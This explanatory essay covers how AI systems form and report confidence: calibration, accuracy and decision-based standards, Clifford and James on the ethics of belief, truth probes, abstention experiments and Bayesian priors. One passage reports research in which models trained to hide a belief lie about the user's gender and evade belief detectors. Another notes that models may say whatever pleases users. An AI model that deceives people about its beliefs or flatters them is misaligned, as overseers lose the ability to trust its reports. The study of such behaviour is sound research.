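# Normative standards for how AI systems should form and report credences

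## What does it mean to hold a model's probabilities to a standard?

Many AI systems output probabilities. A hospital's model gives the risk that a patient has an infection, a bank's model gives the risk that a borrower will default, and a language model such as ChatGPT may write that it is 80% sure of an answer. Doctors, lenders and ordinary users act on these numbers. Philosophers have long asked what makes such a number good when it expresses a person's belief. The question is also an old one in statistics, where meteorologists faced it when they began to give probabilities of rain.

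Suppose a patient arrives at the hospital with a fever, and a model that receives her temperature, blood counts and age gives a 30% chance of infection. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model has credences, its credence that she has an infection would be 0.3. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences at all.

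Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a patient having an infection. Whether or not the laboratory finds one, the result alone doesn't make 0.3 a mistake, because a 30% chance is compatible with either outcome. A standard for credences therefore has to evaluate the 0.3 by something other than this one patient's result.

### Where the number comes from

The hospital's model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It combines the patient's measurements into a score and converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is its only output.

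Researchers can attribute credences to a language model in several ways. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Keeling and Street, a researcher can prompt a model to mark the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club" as true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True". If it is 0.75, the researcher attributes to the model a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film.

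Longer answers are harder to assess because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014, however confident the model may be in the claim. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct for length. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

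Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got round this by having a model propose an answer and then judge it. Their measure P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. They also trained models to output P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any particular answer is proposed. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source text, as a measure of knowledge should.

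A researcher can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate runs, the researcher can infer a confidence of about 95% in that answer. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the estimate for Fincher is only 40%.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states, the arrays of numbers that pass from layer to layer, to predict something such as whether repeated answers will agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) took probe readings before the model began its answer. On factual questions, a crude classifier given only the words of the question usually did as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. An early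 reading may therefore reflect only the question's surface features, and nothing the model has computed about it.

The last signal is *verbalised confidence*, the confidence level that a language model writes in its answer. Most users see no other.

These signals are not interchangeable. In the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, raw verbalised confidence had almost no correlation with either the probes or the agreement among repeated answers (0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Studies also disagree on whether verbalised confidence is better than token probabilities, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a language model is "well calibrated" or "overconfident" therefore has to specify which signal it refers to.

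### Forming a credence and reporting it

A system's *report* is the confidence it states to a user, in a number or in words. A good credence can be reported poorly. For example, the hospital's software might compute an excellent credence of 0.3 but then display only the words "low risk". A system can also faithfully report a badly formed credence.

In language models, the gap between stated and internal confidence looks wide. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10, and compared each rating with the token probability of the chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. They describe the stated number as a "lossy channel" that carries only some of the internal signal. They also acknowledge that token probabilities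 are not a sure guide to a model's credence. The weak correlation therefore shows that the two signals differ, but not which of them, if either, is the credence.

Ghosh and colleagues have a more telling result because they compared models' stated confidence with their choices. They gave models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. With probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. In a separate prompt, the same models had stated a confidence of 90 or more on 13,121 of 15,000 items, yet they passed on 26.8% of those items. A system that acted on a credence of at least 0.9 would never have passed, so the models' stated confidence did not guide their choices.

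An internal confidence signal does seem to guide behaviour in larger models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, as if the models compared it with a threshold. The researchers then altered the internal state of one model, Gemma 3 27B, and found that it abstained less when pushed towards high confidence and more when pushed towards low confidence. Token probabilities and verbalised confidence each captured only part of the internal state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that the models it tested computed a confidence signal around the time they produced the answer, stored it, and retrieved it when prompted for a number. The conceptual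 distinction between forming and reporting a credence therefore matches two separate steps in these models.

Because reports and credences are separate, good reports don't show that a model has good credences. A model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street therefore distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a useful probability. The useful probability may be enough for a hospital, but not for someone who wants the model to be honest about its own state.

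### Four standards and a case that divides them

Under the *evidential standard*, a credence should match how strongly the system's evidence supports the claim. *Calibration* applies to groups of cases. Among all the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of infection, 30% should turn out to have one. *Accuracy* is how close the probabilities are to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has an infection, 0 if not), averaged over cases. Lower scores are better. Under the *decision-relevant standard*, probabilities are as good as the decisions that people or machines base on them.

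Suppose 300 of 1,000 feverish patients have an infection, and two models estimate each patient's risk. The flat model gives everyone a probability of 0.3. The test-based model gives 0.9 to the 300 patients who test positive on a blood test, of whom 240 have an infection, and 0.05 to the 700 who test negative, of whom 60 do. If a missed infection does 15 times as much harm as a needless course of antibiotics, treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above one in sixteen, or 6.25%.

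| Standard | Flat model | Test-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Ignores the test | Uses the test, but goes too far both ways |
| Calibration | Perfect | Off: 90% stated against 80% infected, 5% against 8.6% |
| Accuracy (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.107 |
| Decisions (total harm, in needless treatments) | 700 | 960 |

The test-based model is far more accurate but does more harm. Its estimate of 0.05 for patients who test negative is only slightly too low, but it falls below the 6.25% threshold for treatment, so 60 infections go untreated. The flat model leads doctors to treat everybody, which is wasteful but does less harm overall, given how much worse a missed infection is than a needless treatment. If a missed infection were only four times as bad, the test-based model would do less harm, with a total of 300 compared with 700 for the flat model.

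A model that gave 0.80 and 0.086 would do at least as well as either model on every line of the table. The standards agree here about the ideal but disagree about imperfect models, which include every model in use.

In practice, a better-calibrated measure can also be less accurate. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all the signals, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than agreement among repeated answers (an average gap of 0.037 against 0.070) but less accurate (a Brier score of 0.171 against 0.147). The models had answered about 28% of the questions correctly, and the verbalised figures, after adjustment, stayed close to that rate. Much like the flat model's probabilities, they were right on average but gave little help in telling good answers from bad ones.

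### Clifford, James and the human debate

The best-known defence of the evidential standard is an 1877 essay by the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) recounts his example of a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound, talks himself out of the worry, sells tickets and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. The owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford argues that he had no right to believe it, because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence.

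The second ending shows how Clifford's standard differs from accuracy. The ship arrives safely, so the owner's belief was true and would earn a good score on a measure that compares beliefs with outcomes. Clifford instead judges how the owner formed the belief.

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that evidence cannot always settle the matter and that waiting for it is itself a choice. He argued that a person may let feeling decide only when the evidence cannot, both options are live possibilities for that person, the choice is unavoidable, and something important depends on it. He granted that it is better to wait in most scientific questions. His exceptions include cases where believing something helps make it true. For example, someone who trusts that a new acquaintance likes them, and behaves accordingly, is more likely to be liked.

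James also saw that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are two rules, and that a person can follow one at the expense of the other. Someone who believes nothing, for example, avoids error but knows nothing. Designers of tests for language models face the same trade-off. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Because this scoring applies only James's first rule, a model that always guesses does best.

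The underlying question in this dispute is whether only evidence bears on what to believe. Philosophers distinguish epistemic norms, which concern truth and knowledge, from moral norms and from prudential norms, which concern a person's own good. If expecting to survive would improve a cancer patient's chances, the patient has a prudential reason to expect it, even though the evidence may not support that belief. Evidentialists reply that a belief's usefulness does nothing to justify it.

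Clifford and James wrote mainly about outright belief. In 1690, John Locke had already asked people to proportion the firmness of a belief to the strength of the evidence, which is close to the evidential standard for credences. A model that can give a credence of 0.3 need not choose between believing and disbelieving. The doctor must still decide later whether to treat the patient or send her home. An evidentialist can therefore accept James's point that stakes matter to the treatment decision and still deny that they matter to the credence.

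### What a system ought to believe, and who ought to see to it

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024), Ma and Valton begin by observing that many AI systems profile people: they form beliefs about individuals from statistics about groups to which those individuals belong. When police officers do this by race, many people see a moral wrong as well as a possible error. Ma and Valton argue that the same scrutiny should extend to AI systems' "predictive beliefs", such as a 75% chance that a patient has some condition. They count these as beliefs because they guide what the system does, though they would accept the term "belief-like states". They aim to open a field and leave a full rebuttal of evidentialism for elsewhere, but they reject it, holding that practical and moral considerations can bear on what a system should believe and that a belief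 may itself wrong someone.

They ask what a system *ought* to believe, and separate this from whether its beliefs are true or justified. They draw here on the philosopher Conor McHugh. A prescriptive norm states what someone ought, may or ought not do, such as a rule that a hospital must test a model on its own patients before doctors see its output. An evaluative norm, such as a Brier score, rates things as better or worse without requiring any action. Philosophers dispute which kind of norm ties belief to truth. McHugh favours the evaluative reading, but Greenberg and Cowie (2017), in *Is the Norm on Belief Evaluative?*, reply that his arguments do not establish it.

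An "ought" needs someone to act on it. This makes it awkward to apply even to people's beliefs, because, as Chrisman (2008) observes in *Ought to Believe*, we do not control our beliefs as we control many ordinary actions. It is more awkward to apply to a classifier with fixed settings. We can say that a thermometer ought to read 38 degrees when the patient's temperature is 38, but that is a demand on the manufacturer.

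A language model is a less clear case, because it can take instructions. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence level, and the models' abstentions changed when the researchers changed that level. In this limited sense, a norm can be addressed to a model. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) goes further and proposes written norms for how a model should weigh evidence, judge sources and handle uncertainty. It argues that filtering outputs comes too late to correct the reasoning behind them.

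Such norms take effect largely through training, where the "ought" concerns what the training process should reward. Kadavath and colleagues applied a norm of this kind when they trained models to predict which questions they could answer. But people design the training process, so a demand on it is a demand on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a demand of developers directly. They found no calibration figures in the public documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and want developers to publish a calibration score beside every benchmark result. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends such demands to the technical and social institutions that let people check what a system tells them. Ma and Valton allow that future systems might be responsible for their own beliefs, but hold that responsibility for present systems' beliefs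 generally lies with the people who design or deploy them.

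## Does a model have credences that a standard could govern?

The hospital's software displays 0.3 whether or not anything inside it counts as a credence. If nothing does, a rule that credences should match the evidence does not apply to the software, although people can still compare the number with what happens to patients. Whether a model has credences is a harder question for language models than for classifiers, because language models write sentences such as "I am 80% sure", and a person who wrote that would be describing a state of mind.

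### Three claims about credence talk

Keeling and Street argue that most researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally. When researchers say "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*", they are attributing confidence in a claim about the world, not only describing which token is likely to come next. Many of them also want models to be honest, not just to produce a useful number, and a model cannot be honest about a confidence it does not have.

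The second claim is that such credences plausibly exist. Behaviourists treat a credence as something a theorist constructs from a person's choices. If the person's preferences among bets are consistent enough, one set of probabilities represents those preferences. Mentalists treat a credence as a real psychological state that helps cause the choices. Keeling and Street think researchers mean the mentalist kind, because researchers expect confidence to explain how a model works.

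The case that models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. A model that navigates a simulated environment by text commands may succeed because it has degrees of confidence about the layout, or only because it exploits statistical patterns in language. Probes can also predict from a model's internal states, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. But they could do this even if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. And even if the states are like beliefs, they need not come in degrees. Keeling and Street therefore call the evidence inconclusive.

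Their third claim is that the usual measurements may be wrong even if models have credences. A written confidence level is one random draw from many the model could have produced. Asking repeatedly reduces the effect of chance, but the result still depends on settings the user chooses, such as *temperature*, which controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. The model gives each token a score *x*, and at temperature *T* the token's probability is proportional to e^(*x*/*T*). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.63 at 2, though the model is unchanged. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a principled choice, but they find no account of why the frequencies of answers at that temperature should match credences.

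A different problem with token probabilities is that they attach to words, while credences attach to propositions. Suppose a researcher asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to "Sure" and other affirmations, 0.15 to denials, 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant words. Its credence could be 0.60 (counting only "Yes"), 0.70 (counting all affirmations) or 0.82 (affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials). Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Counting only "Yes" favours one word arbitrarily, and counting all affirmations lets irrelevant words lower the credence. The last rule ignores "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim as much as "Yes" does. Rewording the question can also change all these probabilities.

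### Four conditions for a belief-like state

If a model's outputs are a poor guide to its credences, researchers can read and edit every number in its network, though they cannot pay it for a good forecast as they can a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like.

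*Accuracy* requires that what a probe decodes from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain it. For example, a representation that responded only to how often names appear together might mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and it would fail this requirement if it made such mistakes throughout.

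*Coherence* requires the decoded values to fit together logically, or to obey the laws of probability if they are degrees of belief. Rewording a sentence should not change its value. A representation is incoherent if it gives 0.9 to both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France".

*Uniformity* requires one method of decoding to work across subjects. A representation fails this condition if it works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity in real models. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the internal direction separating true from false seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the condition as partly practical, since a model could track truth piecemeal, which researchers would struggle to decode.

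*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. A researcher edits its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model contains but does not use.

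Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, which would be closer to the evidential standard, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. Accuracy and coherence therefore help determine whether a state is a belief at all, before anyone uses them to grade it. A state that was wrong about everything obvious would not count as a credence. This still leaves many credences for a standard to assess, because the accuracy condition covers only settled, familiar facts, and a model that is right about capital cities can still be badly wrong about a patient.

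### What truth probes detect

Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested two probing methods proposed for reading a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on sentences labelled true or false, so their method relied on accuracy. Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence, looking for a representation whose values for related sentences were consistent with each other.

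Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Their probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, and guessing would give about 50%. This happened even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The coherence method also failed on negated sentences.

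More data may not fix this problem. Researchers can test a probe only on claims whose truth is settled, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detects one of these properties will look like a truth detector until it is used on claims where that property and truth differ. Requiring coherence doesn't rule out these properties either, because what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent.

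Later methods handle negation better. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions, and introduce a probe that can also classify a statement as neither true nor false.

Probes face a harder test when a model's statements contradict what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and checked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One model, which had learned to treat the user as female, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors that read internal states or token probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted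 to lie, but only 0.50 (chance) to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

A language model that judged the written reasoning scored higher, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. This bias is hard to avoid, because anyone who tests a belief detector must already know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

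### Confidence that guides a choice

There is better evidence that models use their credences. Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment on abstention, with the main results coming from GPT-4o. In the first phase, the model could not abstain and answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each chosen answer, which they adjusted using 1,000 other questions so that its confidence would better match its accuracy.

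In the second phase, the researchers told the model to decline if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its first-phase confidence predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the question's wording and topic, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. Because the first phase offered no way to decline, this confidence cannot simply be a by-product of deciding to decline.

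In the third phase, the researchers altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They averaged its states over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while it processed new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

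That breakdown deserves less weight than the effect itself. The researchers sorted questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so their edit may have pushed Gemma directly towards or away from declining. They also used this gap to measure the change in confidence. Since Gemma always chose the most probable option, a change in the gap is almost the same as a change in whether it declined. The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but less clearly that this state is confidence.

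In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to judge silently how likely their answer was to be correct, and to answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction perfectly would answer at any threshold below 80%. GPT-4o was already as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. It was much more cautious than instructed, but it did respond to the stated threshold, which influenced its choices about as much as its earlier confidence did.

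Other models weighed confidence against the threshold differently. One extra point of confidence should offset a one-point increase in the threshold, but it offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen 80B, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. Gemma barely reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it declined to answer only 4% of questions in the second phase. Whether a model acts on its confidence therefore depends partly on which model it is and how the instruction is worded.

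A state can also guide behaviour without tracking the truth well. Gemma's internal state just before it answered does fairly well on use but poorly on accuracy, separating right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The older truth probes were accurate on simple sentences, but their accuracy alone did not show that the model used what they detected. None of these studies identifies one representation that clearly meets all four conditions.

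### How stable are the beliefs?

People's beliefs mostly persist from one day to the next, and Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's must too. A strong belief can still be unstable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" about equally, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more likely to change than its belief about Paris.

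They define the stability of a belief *P* as

γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*).

Here *x* stands for each other statement in the test set that the model believes or leaves undecided, and Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of any statement that a probe classes as believed. If *x* stands for 1,000 statements, and Pr(*P* | *x*) is above *t* for 880 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.88. The researchers estimated the conditional probabilities by probing the model's internal state as it processed sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

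Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and challenged the model about each three times. The model's support for the less stable belief fluctuated more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was distinguishable from statistical noise in only 11. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models (2025)* describes another test, which counts as true some statements that are neither true nor false and measures how the model's beliefs shift.

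When Dies and colleagues checked coherence, no more than 0.21% of the pairs they measured satisfied their probability rules exactly, but typical adjustments of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per number would have made the rest coherent. A model's probabilities may therefore be close enough to coherent for talk of credences to be useful. However, the figures come from probes, and the researchers warn against treating them as direct observations of one underlying set of credences. Stability also isn't good in itself, since a false belief that no counter-evidence changes is very stable.

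### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics argue that a model trained only to predict text reproduces patterns without understanding them, like a "stochastic parrot". If so, its "80% sure" would express nothing. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply that the goal of training does not determine how a model achieves it, and that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it. They cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

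This is a good reply to the claim that language models cannot represent anything, but it doesn't establish that they have beliefs, because beliefs also have to guide action towards goals. Goldstein and Levinstein consider that question open. Coding agents, which plan and carry out long software tasks, are easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But their goals come from a user's prompt, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein discuss start each session without memory of the last.

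Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues, who compare what language models do to role play, observe that a small change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. If a model gives one confidence as a cautious doctor and another as a cheerful salesman, perhaps neither is the model's own. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs, and the model might not believe everything it says.

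Either reply makes it harder to apply standards to credences. If every conversation creates a new believer, calibration measured over 10,000 conversations describes a population of believers rather than any one of them. If the model outputs whatever will please people, its reports are poor evidence of its credences.

The philosopher Grace Helton's account of belief gives another reason for scepticism. She argues that a state is a belief only if its holder ought to revise it given strong counter-evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use it, so the model may be unable to revise what it learned. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the model can still adjust to new information within a conversation. How well it does so is a separate question, but their reply suggests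 that a norm of revision can govern what a model concludes during a conversation, whereas a demand to correct its stored knowledge has to go to the people who train it.

A further problem is that different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbalised and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped to predict abstention when they controlled for the other. If a credence is whatever guides the choice, there is some reason to call each number the credence. Even if both are partial measurements of one internal state, a sceptic can reply that such a state need not contain a single number that counts as the model's credence in a proposition.

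### If only the outputs can be judged

Even if the sceptics are right that language models have no credences, the calibration and accuracy standards still apply unchanged, because they compare numbers with outcomes. The decision-relevant standard also applies, since a doctor can act well or badly on a number that expresses nobody's belief. The earlier comparison of the flat and test-based hospital models, for example, did not depend on either model having beliefs.

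The numbers a model reports need a meaning, but the model may not need a mind for them to have one. Goldstein and Levinstein separate having a mind from speaking meaningfully with the example of a person who has beliefs but pronounces French sentences without knowing the language. Mandelkern and Linzen have suggested the converse for language models, that their words could be meaningful because the models belong to a human linguistic community. Risk scores are a simpler case, because the developers and the hospital can specify which event a score of 0.3 refers to.

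Part of the evidential standard still applies. Anyone who sees the blood test can judge whether 0.3 fits it, and can change the test result to see whether the number changes. But Clifford faulted the shipowner for how he came to his belief. Judging a model that way requires facts about its internal processing, though the model might need only a belief-like state rather than a full human-style credence.

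If a model has no credences, a norm of honesty about confidence cannot apply to it, because a statement such as "I am 80% sure" can be miscalibrated but cannot misreport what the model believes. A modest version of the norm would apply if the model had a belief-like state that guides its choices, since its stated confidence should then agree with that state.

A standard that judges only outputs has to apply to a complete system, with its prompt and settings fixed, because the same model produces different numbers at different temperatures and under different wordings. A hospital can fix these and test the system on its own patients, but good results may not carry over to new patients. The early truth probes did well until researchers tested them on statements containing "not", and a hospital's model could likewise be relying on a feature that correlates with infection only among the test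 patients. Looking inside the model could reveal this before new patients arrive, so even someone who judges only outputs has a reason to study the model's internals.

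## Should a model's credence follow its evidence?

To apply the evidential standard, one needs a way to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. Philosophers usually turn to the mathematics of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. A system starts with a *prior*, its credence in a hypothesis *H* before some new evidence *E* arrives. On learning *E*, it should adopt as its new credence, or *posterior*, the credence it already gave to *H* on the supposition that *E* was true. Philosophers call this rule *conditionalisation*, and Bayes' theorem supplies the number:

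P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

Suppose 1% of the feverish patients at a clinic have an infection. A blood test comes back positive for 90% of infected patients and, wrongly, for 5% of the others. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have an infection, and 90 of them test positive. Another 495 positive results come from the 9,900 uninfected patients. A patient with a positive test therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of infection, or about 15%. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by the *likelihood ratio*, which is 18 (90% divided by 5%), but the odds started at only 1 to 99.

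A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability appeals to bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, when exactly one of the two will happen. The agent would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on B. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and return $1 whichever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The philosopher David Lewis constructed a similar set of bets, placed at different times, against anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditionalisation.

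These arguments show only that credences should be consistent with one another. A model that started with a credence of 0.99 in infection, against all the clinic's records, could still avoid every Dutch book. An evidentialist therefore also has to say what counts as a model's evidence and which priors are acceptable.

### What a model has as evidence

A language model's evidence could include everything in its training data. But training adjusts the model's weights without giving it a copy of the data to consult, and it may be unable to reproduce most of what it processed. It seems harsh to fault a model's credence for failing to reflect one article among billions.

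At the other extreme, the evidence could include only what the model's computation can use. This is too lenient. A model that ignored the blood test would meet the standard, because the test would not be part of its evidence.

What evidence a model can use also depends on how much computation it does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models the results of coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. When the prompt listed 64 tosses one by one, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of heads raised the estimate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by only about two points. When the model first wrote out a count of the heads from the same kind of list, the estimate rose by nearly ten points.

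For a deployed system, it makes sense to count the prompt and any retrieved documents as evidence, whether or not the model uses them, because the system's operators chose to supply them and can often give the model more computation. Training data is better treated as a source of the prior. A single answer draws on both, which is one reason *Epistemic Constitutionalism* includes a principle of provenance, under which a system should distinguish what comes from training, inference, the conversation and outside sources so that people can trace errors.

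### Where the prior comes from

Even before training, a network's architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Machine-learning researchers call this *inductive bias*, and every learner needs it. For example, infinitely many formulas fit the numbers 2, 4, 6 but continue differently, so a learner cannot conclude from the data alone that 8 comes next.

A model's trained weights act as a prior for each new prompt. Suppose a hospital where 10% of feverish patients have an infection trains a classifier, and a clinic where the rate is 1% uses it. A positive test raises the probability of infection from 10% to 67% at the hospital, but only from 1% to 15% at the clinic. A classifier that reports 67% at the clinic may have updated correctly on the test result but started from the hospital's 10% rate instead of the clinic's 1%.

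The clinic's records show which prior is better here. Where there are no such records, philosophers disagree about whether the evidence determines which prior is better. According to the *uniqueness* thesis, a given body of evidence justifies at most one credence in a claim. Roger White defends it by arguing that if the evidence permitted both belief and disbelief, reasoning to a belief would be no better than taking a pill that produced one of the two at random. *Permissivists* hold that reasonable people can respond differently to the same evidence because, for example, they give different weight to simplicity or to each of James's two rules, seeking truth and avoiding error.

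One proposal is to set the prior by giving equal credence to every possibility that one has no reason to favour, but the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. For a coin of unknown bias, spreading credence evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 66.7% for heads after 7 heads in 10 tosses. The Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians use and which spreads credence evenly over a different scale, gives 68.2%. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both give 70.0%. Reasonable priors therefore tend to lead to similar credences when data is plentiful, so the dispute about uniqueness matters most when data is scarce.

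Two developers can train equally accurate classifiers on the same records and still get different risk estimates for the same patient. The uniqueness view implies that at least one of the estimates is unjustified, whereas a permissivist can accept both. Researchers who test models avoid the problem by supplying the prior themselves. Filbry and colleagues did so because a posterior can be correct only relative to a prior.

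### Which group does the patient belong to?

A similar problem arises even with good statistics. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain rash have an infection, and so do 20% of patients who recently had surgery. These figures don't determine the risk for a patient who has the rash and recently had surgery. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

The two rates do not determine an answer. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients with the rash have an infection, as do 200 of 1,000 surgical patients. If 100 patients belong to both groups, all or none of those 100 could have an infection without changing either rate.

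An extra assumption makes it possible to estimate the patient's risk. If the rash and surgery are independent among infected patients, and also among uninfected ones, her odds of infection are the odds in the first group times the odds in the second, divided by the odds among all patients. If 10% of all patients have an infection, her risk is about 11%. If only 2% do, it is about 39%, which is higher than the rate in either group. These estimates depend heavily on the independence assumption, which the two groups' rates give no reason to accept.

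The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If the hospital has records of 100 patients with both features, it should use those. But the advice soon stops helping, because adding the patient's age, medicines and blood type shrinks the class to very few people, and eventually to one.

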